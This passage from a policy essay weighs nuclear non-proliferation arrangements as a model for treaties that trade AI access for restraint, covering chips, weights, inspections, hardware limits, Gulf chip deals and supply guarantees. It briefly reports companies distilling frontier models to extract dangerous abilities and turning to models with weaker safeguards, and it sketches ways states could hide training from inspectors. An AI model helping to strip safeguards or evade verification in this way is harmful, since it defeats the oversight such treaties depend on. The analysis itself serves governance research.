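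New chips would make the fall steeper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If the supplier kept replacing the recipient's chips with newer ones that drew the same total power, the run would take only about 13 days after three years. This estimate multiplies two uncertain trends, so the exact number means little, but it suggests that the parties would have to keep revising the number of chips they treat as safe.

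A shorter run may not bring the state closer to the frontier, because developers in frontier states would use the same new methods, probably on many more chips. The state could approach a fixed level of capability while falling further behind the leaders. If the treaty is meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach, the number of chips it allows would have to fall over time, but the state could safely have more chips than that if the aim is only to preserve the frontier states' lead.

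The formula also leaves out much of what makes training difficult:

- **Networking.** During training, chips constantly exchange results. A fleet scattered among hospitals and ministries with ordinary connections would achieve far less than 40 percent utilisation. Distance may not be much protection, however, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats a run spread across many separate clusters of 5,000 chips as a realistic concern.
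- **Data.** A run needs trillions of tokens, and developers guard their best data closely. They increasingly generate some of it with powerful models, which is another reason hosted access and chips are more useful together than apart.
- **Skill.** Dennis and colleagues report that top AI researchers can earn over $1 million a year, and that only a fifth of those trained in India in 2022 were thought to have stayed there.
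- **Failures.** The formula counts one successful run. A team usually needs many smaller experiments first, and an inexperienced team would probably waste some large runs as well.

These omissions make the estimate too short for most recipients. Nuclear breakout estimates similarly leave out the work of turning bomb material into a weapon. An experienced team with its data ready and its methods tested could come close to the estimated time.

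### Weights and training know-how

A state that holds a model's weights no longer needs the supplier to run it, so if supply stops, the state loses only future versions. According to Toner, someone who stole the weights would gain the model's abilities without needing the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and a lawful recipient would gain the same. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which is small enough to copy.

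A recipient could not repeat the original training run from a model's weights, because they contain neither the training data nor the method. But the weights would give it a strong starting point for further training. It could also distill the model as much as it liked, since the supplier would see none of the requests. The supplier could not reverse the transfer, even if someone later discovered a dangerous ability in the model. The weights would lose value as newer models appeared. A transfer also adds less when the models that anyone can download are closer to the frontier.

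Training know-how includes model designs, the sequence of training steps and the practical knowledge of people who have trained models before. Toner notes that a valuable secret may take only a few sentences to write down, and that researchers often take such secrets with them when they change employers. Once a supplier has shared such secrets, it cannot take them back. Intruders can also steal them, as in 2023, when one copied details of OpenAI's methods from the company's internal messages.

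Dennis and colleagues point out that know-how alone does little for a country without chips and data. Combined with chips, it could bring a recipient closer to frontier development than any other form of access could. In the formula, better methods reduce C, and experienced engineers raise u. A team that got 20 percent utilisation from its chips would take twice as long as one that got 40 percent.

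Technical help can be given without any of this. A course on using AI in hospitals teaches almost nothing about training a frontier model, but a year in a frontier laboratory might teach a lot.

| Form of access | What the recipient gains | What it keeps if supply stops | How far it shortens the path to frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished applications | Ready-made tools | Completed work, experienced users | Hardly at all |
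| Hosted access | A model for its own products | Software and saved answers | Somewhat, through distillation and help with research |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A model adapted to local needs | Its examples and some skill | A little more than hosted access |
| Inference capacity abroad | Reserved computing power | Software and saved outputs | Little if the supplier controls what runs; otherwise a lot, until it is cut off |
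| Chips at home | Control over what it runs | The chips, which slowly become outdated | A lot, if it also has data and skill |
| Transferred weights | A finished model to run and change | The model, permanently | A lot towards the present frontier, less towards future ones |
| Training know-how | The ability to train better models | Everything it has learned | Little without chips, very far with them |

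Combinations of these forms of access matter as much as each form alone. A package of hosted access, 10,000 chips and a training programme would give the recipient a source of training data, the hardware to use it on and people with the skills to do so, even though the package might look cautious because it contains no weights.

### Where the reactor comparison fails

A country can run a power reactor without an enrichment plant if another country supplies the fuel, as Russia does for Bushehr. The electricity is no more dangerous than electricity from coal. The supplier can therefore deliver the whole civilian benefit while keeping the most sensitive technology at home, which is why the Article IV exchange works where it does.

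Hosted AI offers part of the same separation, but unlike electricity, the service itself may be dangerous. The same ability in a general model may be useful or dangerous depending on who uses it. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software so that engineers can repair it may also be able to help someone attack the hospital. Knowledge of how viruses spread is useful for vaccines and potentially for weapons.

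Anthropic reports evidence that general and dangerous capabilities are hard to separate even in training. In its research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when its training exchanges contained little about those subjects, apparently because general reasoning carries over from one field to another. The distilled model also lacked the original's safeguards.

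A supplier can still block some uses of a model it hosts. Anthropic gave its Fable model stronger safeguards against cyber misuse, and says that Zhipu eventually gave up trying to extract Fable's cyber skills. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. If that account is right, safeguards can separate useful from dangerous abilities to some extent, but one supplier's safeguards are less effective when other suppliers' are weaker.

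Narrow AI applications resemble a nuclear reactor more closely than general-purpose models do. A program that only reads chest scans cannot plan a cyberattack, whoever uses it. A treaty that promised only such programs would be much safer, but it would leave out the general-purpose abilities that make frontier AI valuable enough to bargain over.

### The case against the nuclear framework

Some critics reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology entirely. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes three objections. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is as a weapon. Second, AI has no input like enriched uranium or plutonium that a few states can withhold. Third, even the oldest, crudest bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually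 with performance.

The objection about inputs is the most damaging to an access guarantee. The article describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent for AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make comparable ones. Better algorithms also reduce the need for the best chips. If freely available models were good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, few states would accept limits in exchange for access to slightly better ones.

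The contrast is less sharp than the article suggests, though. Countries have to manufacture plutonium and enriched uranium, which the article describes as scarce minerals. Suppliers tried to control the equipment and knowledge for making them but sometimes failed, as with Iraq. Chips are also difficult to manufacture, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The objection fits model weights and training methods much better, since anyone who has them can copy them at almost no cost.

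Because AI becomes more valuable gradually, no particular amount of computation turns a harmless model into a forbidden one. This makes AI breakout time harder to define, and any figure in a treaty would be partly arbitrary. It also makes sharing easier, because a supplier can offer last year's model and hold back this year's, whereas no fraction of a bomb would be safe to offer under the NPT. The critics accept that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might give its owner a decisive and lasting advantage, though they regard the idea as ambiguous and unproven. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for that possibility, so this disagreement is largely about where AI is heading.

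The article instead recommends bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technology already in wide use. Such bodies would suit finished applications well. But standards for safe use would not require any state to stop developing frontier AI, so they offer little to anyone who believes some development has to stop.

Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, defends the comparison on different grounds in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts that the differences are significant and lists several more, including the difficulty of detecting AI development, the leading role of private companies and disagreement about how serious the risks are. But she argues that most uses of the analogy do not require the two technologies to be closely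 alike. Nuclear history provides concepts for describing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss and helps identify plans that are likely to fail. It is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

One of her examples is the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to react the same way to an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This warning applies even if chips are not like uranium.

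This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but a weaker reason to copy the Article IV exchange. Hatz herself says that transferring a policy directly would require the two fields to be closely similar. Computing power that stays in the supplier's data centre is reasonably similar to reactor fuel, because the recipient uses it up and has to come back for more. Weights and know-how are different because the recipient keeps them. Even for hosted models the comparison with fuel only partly holds, since the recipient can save the answers and reuse them.

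## How shared AI could be kept to permitted uses

Nuclear safeguards grew out of counting material, so they carry over fairly well to AI chips but badly to the models that run on them. If someone takes fuel from a reactor store, the inspectors' count comes up short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, so nothing is missing.

### Counting material and looking elsewhere

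Under the NPT, each non-nuclear-weapon state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. These standard inspections cover only sites with nuclear material, so a state could pass all of them while doing forbidden work in a building it had never declared. Iraq and North Korea exposed this gap in the early 1990s.

The response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, laboratories and uranium mines. They can ask for access at short notice, take environmental samples over a wide area and follow up inconsistencies at undeclared sites. The NPT does not require the protocol, but 144 states and Euratom, the European nuclear body, have ratified one, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

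Suppliers add their own conditions. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act sets nine criteria for major nuclear co-operation deals, known as 123 agreements. Among other things, the buyer must keep everything it receives under permanent safeguards and get American consent before enriching supplied uranium or passing it on. If the buyer tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand its goods back. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's non-binding guidelines have said since 2011 that members should sell enrichment and reprocessing technology only to countries with the Additional Protocol or a suitable substitute, such as a regional inspection system.

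An AI supplier could copy most of these conditions, including the requirement to get consent before passing a model on. A right to demand the return of supplied goods would work for chips but not for model weights, because the supplier could never be sure it had recovered every copy.

### Different terms for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

In 2009, the United Arab Emirates signed a 123 agreement in which it gave up both enrichment and reprocessing. American officials came to call this commitment the "gold standard", and members of Congress usually include the Additional Protocol in it.

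Saudi Arabia held out for more than a decade and got easier terms in July 2026. Its agreement doesn't require the Additional Protocol, and it permits enrichment if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study, although President Trump has said that it does not allow enrichment. Enrichment would first be limited to 5 percent. The limit could rise to 20 percent after a second study, and by that level most of the work towards weapons-grade uranium is done.

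In place of the protocol, the two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could enter a covered site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there. The agreement covers sites where Saudi Arabia works with the United States but not other future Saudi facilities, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). If a visit left a question unanswered, the two governments would consult the IAEA about what to do next, whereas the protocol lets inspectors ask to see undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, concludes that the safeguards arrangement is better at catching the diversion of supplied material than at finding secret work.

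The administration considers these safeguards adequate. The Cyprus Mail's *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia has long said it could turn to China or Russia instead. The Arms Control Association replies that both countries already co-operate with Saudi Arabia on nuclear matters but have yet to supply it with enrichment technology, and that both should respect the suppliers' group's condition on the Additional Protocol. As of early December 2026, the deal was due to take effect after 14 December unless both chambers of Congress voted to stop it, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026).

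One option for uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without letting Saudi staff see the machines. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology this way. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, notes that nobody has explained how Washington would prevent information leaks or secure the plant in a war. The host government could also seize it. A foreign-owned data centre that runs a closed model on the recipient's territory is a similar black box.

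### Hosted models and the weights behind them

With hosted access, the supplier can start with customer checks like those banks use, which establish who is behind an account, who owns the organisation and where it operates. A treaty recipient would pass them easily, since its ministries would be known and entitled customers. The supplier would therefore rely mainly on monitoring usage, examining the requests, the answers, their timing and their volume.

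A distillation campaign might show up as millions of systematically varied questions about programming, or as traffic that moves to a new model the day it comes out. A single request is much weaker evidence. If a country sent 10 million requests a day and an automatic filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have 10,000 false alarms a day, so they would have to look for patterns across accounts. A customer could make those patterns harder to find by spreading its requests among resellers and several suppliers, and reviewers could not see what happened to an answer after it left the supplier's machines.

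Companies already use these methods routinely, which makes them the most mature of the AI safeguards. But they can fail, and according to Anthropic, Alibaba's distillation campaign in spring 2026 lasted more than six weeks.

Keeping control of the weights is a separate safeguard, and it has to protect against theft as well as misuse. An inspector could check who has logged in to the machines, which programs can read the weights and how much data leaves the building. An outgoing file of the wrong size or an unexplained administrator login would indicate a violation, though a careful insider might leave neither trace.

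Commercial suppliers normally keep model weights on their own premises. Protecting the weights is much harder in a building that the recipient's security services could enter. Chips can keep weights encrypted, but Aarne and Petrie warn in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that manufacturers design commercial security features to resist much weaker attackers than a government, and that an attacker may need to break into only one device to extract a model.

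### Registering and locating chips

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to declared nuclear material. A registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from the factory onwards, and inspectors would check the entries against the chips in the racks. A missing chip would be a violation, as would one found in another country.

Network timing could also show roughly where a chip is. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply in four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. This is precise enough to tell Abu Dhabi from Shanghai, but not from a site across the Gulf in Iran. Someone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could also defeat the check by leaving a small computer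 in Abu Dhabi to send the replies while the chip worked elsewhere.

Neither method shows what a chip is computing, or who is renting it from abroad. Both also miss unregistered chips, including smuggled ones and those sold before the registry began. This record-keeping needs no new technology, but governments would have to create the international registry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a registry in its plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. The paper argues for a pause and has a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, but it concedes that some of its mechanisms are not ready to use, particularly those that need hardware changes.

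### Inspecting data centres

An inspector inside a data centre can count the chips, trace the cables, read the power meters and ask for the job log. Ordinary training needs fast links among thousands of chips and tends to run at full power for weeks, while a service that answers the public needs fast links only within small groups of chips and has a lower load when its users are asleep. Extra cabling, undeclared racks or a month of constant load would justify further questions.

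The operator could have an innocent explanation for some of this, such as a government processing documents overnight. It could also disguise a training run by varying the load. To settle the matter, inspectors would need to see the code and data, which the operator may regard as commercial or state secrets. Even that access would not reveal an undeclared second data centre, so an AI agreement would need a right like the Additional Protocol's to visit undeclared sites.

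A large secret site would be difficult to hide, because 10,000 recent chips need about 20 megawatts with cooling, enough for a small town. Several small sites would be easier to hide. Governments and companies already know how to audit data centres, but no international inspectorate audits them for AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have to create one.

### Hardware that limits what chips can do

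Aarne and Petrie propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a sealed enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. This "guarantee processor" would check the chip's work against agreed rules and produce signed statements about what the chip had run. An inspector could read these statements without seeing the code or data.

Al Ramiah and colleagues list four kinds of limit that hardware might enforce:

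- A FLOP cap stops a job once it has used a set amount of computation.
- Offline licensing lets a chip run only while it holds a valid permit, which someone has to renew.
- Model locking restricts the chip to approved models.
- A fixed set lets a chip exchange data quickly only with a small, fixed group of others.

An attempt to break a rule would appear as a blocked job, a damaged enclosure or a chip that stopped reporting. A flaw built into the device before it left the factory might not appear at all. Aarne and Petrie therefore want officials from each bloc present during production and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If the testers examine a share p of all devices, their chance of picking at least one of n tampered devices is

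1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If testers check one device in a thousand, their chance of picking at least one tampered device is 0.1 percent if only one exists, 63 percent if there are 1,000, and nearly 100 percent if there are 10,000. Sampling could therefore protect much better against a secret training fleet than against the theft of a model, which may take only one tampered device. Even with a fleet, the testers would have to recognise the tampering.

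None of this is available as a complete system. Security modules and tamper-resistant casings exist, and Aarne and Petrie expect early versions to be improvised from parts like these. They think a basic version could spread fairly quickly if governments wanted it, but governments would still have to track the many AI chips already in use that lack the extra processor.

### Telling permitted inference from forbidden training

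Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only as well as they can recognise training, and reinforcement learning makes this difficult because it combines training with inference. The model attempts a task many times, which is inference. A program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Only this adjustment is training in the narrow sense.

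A forbidden training run could spend most of its chip time generating text, which looks like permitted use. As a rule of thumb, inference takes two operations per weight per token and training takes six. If a developer generates four attempts for each one it learns from, inference takes 4 × 2 = 8 operations for every 6 of training, or 57 percent of the total. If chips reach 10 percent of their top speed when generating text and 40 percent in training, the chip time divides as 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80 to 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15, so generation takes 84 percent of it. These figures are only illustrative.

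The two parts of training, generating attempts and adjusting the weights, can happen in different buildings. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, about 8,400 could generate attempts overnight in ministries and hospitals while the other 1,600 adjusted the weights elsewhere. An inspector at a hospital would see only a model answering questions, which would look like permitted use.

Inspectors could still notice that the model kept changing. An ordinary service runs the same weights for weeks or months, while reinforcement learning regularly sends new weights to the chips used to generate attempts. Inspectors could compute a fingerprint of the running model, a short number that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with a list of approved versions. Model locking would automate this check.

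This would probably be more reliable than classifying the work by its power use. But it would treat each locally fine-tuned model as a violation until someone approved it, and a country that adapted models to a dozen languages would constantly need approvals. It would also miss distillation, because the approved model would not change. A state could have that model attempt many tasks, then train a different model on the best answers at an undeclared site.

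Limits on communication would help with both. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about four kilobytes, so a group of 16 chips producing 32 such answers a second, the rate assumed in the previous section, sends out about 130 kilobytes a second. At that speed, moving the illustrative model's 200 gigabytes of weights from one group to another would take 18 days, while conventional training exchanges a similar amount of data every few seconds. A cap near 130 kilobytes a second in each direction would let the service run but make ordinary training across groups far too slow to be practical.

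A cap on outgoing data would do less against smaller updates. Fine-tuning often produces a compact add-on file instead of a full set of new weights, and a two-gigabyte file would get through in a little over four hours. The saved answers would get through too, since the service exists to send answers. A real service would also need a higher cap to handle long documents, images and video. Treaty parties could reasonably hope to detect or block a conventional training run on supplied chips. They could make covert reinforcement learning slower and riskier, but no method proposed so far would reliably rule it out.

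### The Gulf chip agreements

The largest recent transfers of AI capacity under government conditions have gone to the Gulf. They are commercial and strategic deals rather than nonproliferation bargains, and neither the announcements nor the stated reasons for the American rule mention a promise by the buyers to forgo frontier AI. The deals still show what a supplier asks for when it sells many chips.

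In November 2025, the US government approved chip sales to G42, an AI company backed by the UAE state, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and presented them as a way to promote American dominance in AI. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy".

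The UAE's terms became much more generous in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows the UAE government, G42, its cloud company Core42 and listed American AI companies building there to receive advanced chips without an export licence. The reasons given in the rule are the UAE's help against Iran, its trade and its investments in the United States. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports a still larger approval for Qatar in November.

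| Date | Buyer | Quantity allowed | Who holds the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42, UAE | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | G42 |
| November 2025 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | Humain |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42 and approved American companies | No licence needed | Each buyer |
| November 2026 | Qatar | 300,000 chips | American-owned data centres, up to 200,000; the state company QAI, the rest |

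The quantities are how many chips may be bought, not how many have been delivered. They are still large for this purpose. Even at the modest chip speed assumed in the previous section, 35,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in just over eight days.

The published conditions are mostly about who gets the chips. The US government had earlier blocked major sales to the Gulf for fear that the chips would end up in China, and the July rule emphasises the UAE's own export controls and the American export control officer stationed there. It names approved end users and keeps existing bans on certain buyers and uses. These conditions resemble nuclear safeguards against diversion, but a G42 training run in Abu Dhabi would not be diversion, and the rule's explanation of its purposes doesn't treat such a run as a problem. The detailed security terms of the 2025 approvals may go further, but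 the public statement mentions them without describing them.

Ownership provides some of the control that inspection would provide under a treaty. In Qatar, American companies will own the buildings that house up to two-thirds of the chips, which is close to the black-box arrangement for uranium enrichment. Core42 is also expanding a site in New York state from 18 to 60 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), and chips there are under the jurisdiction of American courts. Chips in the Gulf also face physical risks. Strikes in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centre zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored in only one of those zones.

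The American government may go further and require a change in the ownership of G42 and Core42. Their licence-free status expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or obtain a new approval. The rule does not define a US company, so it is unclear whether incorporating in an American state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause.

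### What recipients object to

The most immediate complaint about usage monitoring is that it allows surveillance. A ministry's questions to a model could reveal a weak bank, a planned negotiating position or an unannounced outbreak. The supplier could reduce this exposure by having software scan the requests and pass only suspicious patterns to a reviewer, perhaps at an international agency. But the recipient would have to trust the software, and the supplier would still be subject to its own government's laws.

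G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies in the Middle East and Africa that want to use its computing power but keep legal and political control of their data. American law lets investigators with a warrant obtain data from a US company wherever the data is stored. American ownership of G42 would therefore reassure the supplier but expose customers to the US laws they are paying to avoid. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Leber says that American ownership would fatally damage G42's pitch, which he sums up as "we are not subject to US laws".

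Recipients could run their most sensitive work on their own chips and use hosted models for the rest. This is probably the best available compromise on data privacy, but it makes verification harder because those chips can also train models. Signed reports from a guarantee processor would ease this conflict by showing that a chip had been used within the rules, without revealing the work itself.

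Countries might also suspect that the country that designed the processor left a hidden way in. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs either design the device together and justify each choice, or each supply a processor and let the chip run only when both processors agree. Countries outside both blocs could trust the result as long as they did not think the blocs were colluding. The duplicate parts might raise the cost of the safeguards from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price. Joint design would protect against secret switches better than open ones. If the rules include a licence that must be renewed, whoever issues it can still stop the chips.

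The objection to unequal inspection is harder to answer. Recipients would open their data centres to inspectors while frontier states went on training larger models. The nuclear-weapon states have partly answered a similar complaint by accepting versions of the Additional Protocol for their civilian programmes. Frontier states could do the same, which would show that a company with secrets to protect can tolerate inspection, but only a common limit would remove the difference in what each side may build.

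Recipients may also compare their terms with one another's, as the UAE can now compare its own with Saudi Arabia's. The Arms Control Association warns that the Saudi deal sets a precedent for future agreements. If an AI supplier negotiated safeguards country by country, the first states to accept strict ones could, like the UAE, see a later recipient get easier terms. They would therefore have good reason to insist on a clause entitling them to the same terms.

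## How a promise of access could be made reliable

Each side has to rely on the other after giving up some leverage. A supplier could cut off hosted access within hours, and a recipient that had disbanded its frontier programme could not rebuild it in that time. If the supplier had instead delivered chips or weights, it might not get them back if the recipient left the treaty. The two sides might therefore refuse an exchange that could benefit both, because neither can easily bind its future governments.

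Nuclear suppliers and their customers have had the same two fears for decades, and both came up in the long dispute over India's Tarapur power station, near Bombay.

### Tarapur

Under a 1963 agreement, the United States supplied reactors for Tarapur and promised to fuel them until 1993. France had offered India reactors without safeguards, but India chose the partly safeguarded American ones because they came with a favourable loan, according to *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*.

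Congress changed the terms 15 years later with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which made safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities a condition of American exports after a grace period of about two years. India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, would not open all its facilities to inspectors. President Jimmy Carter pledged "every effort consistent with American law" to keep Tarapur supplied, as the Indian news site ThePrint recounts. Because the pledge covered only what American law allowed, it did not protect India from the new Act.

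In April 1978, Carter overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, to send India more than eight tonnes of enriched uranium. India's next two requests were for just under 40 tonnes together. Tarapur's fuel now depended on how American officials read a transitional clause in US law. The State Department thought the clause's grace period covered the requests because they had arrived before a cut-off date in September 1979. The commission disagreed, and in May 1980 it declined to approve them.

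Carter authorised the shipments anyway. He told Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980) that a refusal would let India claim the United States had broken the agreement, which would free India to reprocess the American fuel it already had. Further deliveries would keep American controls on that fuel in force. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

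Congress could still block the shipments if both chambers voted against them. The House did, by 298 to 98. The Office of the Historian's *201. Editorial Note* records that the Senate let them through by 48 to 46. Two senators changing sides would have stopped them.

By 1984, France was delivering the fuel on behalf of the United States. American policy later changed again. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) notes that President George W. Bush promised in 2005 to work for full civil nuclear co-operation with India, which had tested more weapons in 1998 and still had not joined the NPT.

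The Americans, for their part, worried about the plutonium in Tarapur's spent fuel. India claimed the right to extract it, and to use it for any purpose, including weapons, once the supply agreement ended in 1993. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief arguing the American side, called this claim a breach of the agreement and urged Washington to threaten to suspend fuel deliveries while they were still under way. Carter had also seen the deliveries as a source of influence, but had concluded that stopping them would end that influence.

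### The offer of 2004 and the fuel bank

The 1978 Act also committed the United States to supply fuel reliably to countries with sound policies against proliferation, and told the president to seek an international fuel stockpile. Countries would have qualified only if they accepted full safeguards and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants. In 2004 Bush made a similar offer of assured fuel to states that renounced these plants, and Goodman recalls that some governments suspected it was an attempt to take away their right to the technology. They also had a practical reason to be cautious, because a supplier could quickly change its policy after a state that gave up enrichment had gradually lost the people who knew how to do it.

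The fuel bank in Kazakhstan reduces this risk by putting a reserve of fuel under the control of an international agency, the IAEA, which owns the bank. It opened in October 2019 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen and holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, enough to power a large city for three years. Donors gave $150 million, which should cover its costs for 20 years, according to NucNet.

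The IAEA describes the bank as a last resort. A member state can buy from it only if:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted the fuel supply of one of its power plants
- it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement
- the agency's latest safeguards report found no diversion of its declared material
- the agency's Board of Governors is not considering any safeguards issue that concerns it

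The director general decides whether a request meets these conditions. The state pays the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only to make power reactor fuel. It needs the agency's consent to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on.

A state can use the bank without renouncing enrichment. NTI, the foundation that promoted the idea, stresses that participation is voluntary and leaves national rights intact. This avoids the suspicion that met Bush's offer, but states promise no restraint in return for access.

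The suppliers of the bank's uranium have no say over its release. The Arms Control Association (2015) reports that the IAEA's staff always thought this necessary for the bank to be credible. But governments can still influence who qualifies. India could not have used the bank for Tarapur, because it did not accept comprehensive safeguards. A state also cannot use the bank while its case is open before the board, even if inspectors have found no violation. The board's members are governments, including the main nuclear suppliers, so a supplier that wanted to cut off a customer could also try to keep its case open.

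The bank is untested in a crisis. No state has asked it for fuel since it opened, according to the plant's operator, cited in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The lack of requests may only mean that the commercial market works well, and the bank can be useful as insurance even if no state ever draws on it.

Kazakhstan itself wants a uranium reserve that it controls. In November 2026, its president said the country should store enough uranium to supply its planned power plants for more than 100 years (World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan aims for 100-year uranium reserve* (2026)). The reserve would be for Kazakhstan's exclusive use, and would include unmined deposits and a stock of finished fuel at each plant (Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026)). Kazakhstan can insure its supply cheaply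 this way because it mines so much uranium, but few other countries could do the same.

### How dependable AI supply has been

AI has not yet had a case like Tarapur, but the terms of access have already changed abruptly. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which set conditions for exporting advanced American chips to almost every country. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy nothing. Each country in the large group in between could import the equivalent of up to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with the United States.

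That allowance was enough for most commercial needs in most countries, though India would soon have reached it. But the rule set out no way for a country to join the favoured group, which excluded Israel, Poland and Switzerland. The rule also restricted where companies could store the weights of the most powerful models.

In May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. For most countries this removed a limit rather than cutting off access, but a government that had planned data centres around its allowance, or begun negotiating to double it, had to start again after four months. The replacement terms for the Gulf have been more generous, but the UAE's exemption from licensing lapses in April 2027 unless its companies meet new conditions.

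The Carnegie article also recommended using chips as leverage, which is what a recipient would fear. It suggested that Washington could press India to lower its trade barriers and buy American oil and gas instead of Russian, and press the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI. These may be reasonable aims of American foreign policy, but a state that had already given up frontier development in exchange for access would have to make further concessions each time its supplier wanted something else.

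Supply can also fail because officials lack the time to approve it. The Carnegie Endowment warned that dozens of separate deals and thousands of licence decisions could overwhelm the responsible departments and halt exports by accident. The Biden administration took months to help arrange one deal between Microsoft and G42. A treaty could guard against this by treating an export as approved if the government does not answer within a fixed time.

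Companies also make their own decisions about supply. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and in 2026 its Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out on restricted terms. A company may have good reason to hold back a dangerous model, but a treaty that promised access to "frontier models" would leave unclear whether a recipient could claim the full model, only a version with its riskiest abilities blocked, or neither.

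### Several suppliers and a shared reserve

The simplest protection is to buy from more than one company. How much this helps depends on whether the companies could all fail together. Suppose each supplier has a chance p of stopping service in a given year for reasons of its own, and a single event, such as an export ban, has a chance q of stopping all of them. With n suppliers, the chance of losing every one is

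q + (1 − q)pⁿ

Suppose each supplier has a 10 percent chance of stopping service, and its government has a 5 percent chance of stopping every supplier in the country. A customer with one supplier then has a 14.5 percent chance of losing service. Three suppliers in the same country reduce that to 5.1 percent, but even a hundred could not bring it below 5 percent, because the government could stop them all. If the customer had three more suppliers in another country with the same risks, the chance would fall to about 0.3 percent, provided the two governments acted independently.

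Having suppliers in rival countries could also let a recipient ignore a justified cut-off. To prevent this, suppliers would need to agree to replace one another after a political refusal but not after a violation, and to let a third party decide which had occurred. The IAEA's director general has a similar role for the fuel bank.

A shared compute reserve would let states insure one another. Suppose 20 states each need 10,000 chips, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its supply in a given year. A shared reserve of 30,000 chips could supply three states at once and would fall short in 1.6 percent of years. If each state kept its own full reserve, they would need 200,000 chips in total. But if one supplier government cut off all 20 states, the shared reserve would cover only 15 percent of their needs. It would therefore work better against fires, bankruptcies and disputes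 with individual states than against a change in US policy.

The reserve's operator could rent out the chips on condition that customers gave them up at short notice, and use the income to replace them as they became outdated. But this would make the fuel bank's rule against distorting the commercial market harder to follow, because the reserve would compete with ordinary cloud companies every day.

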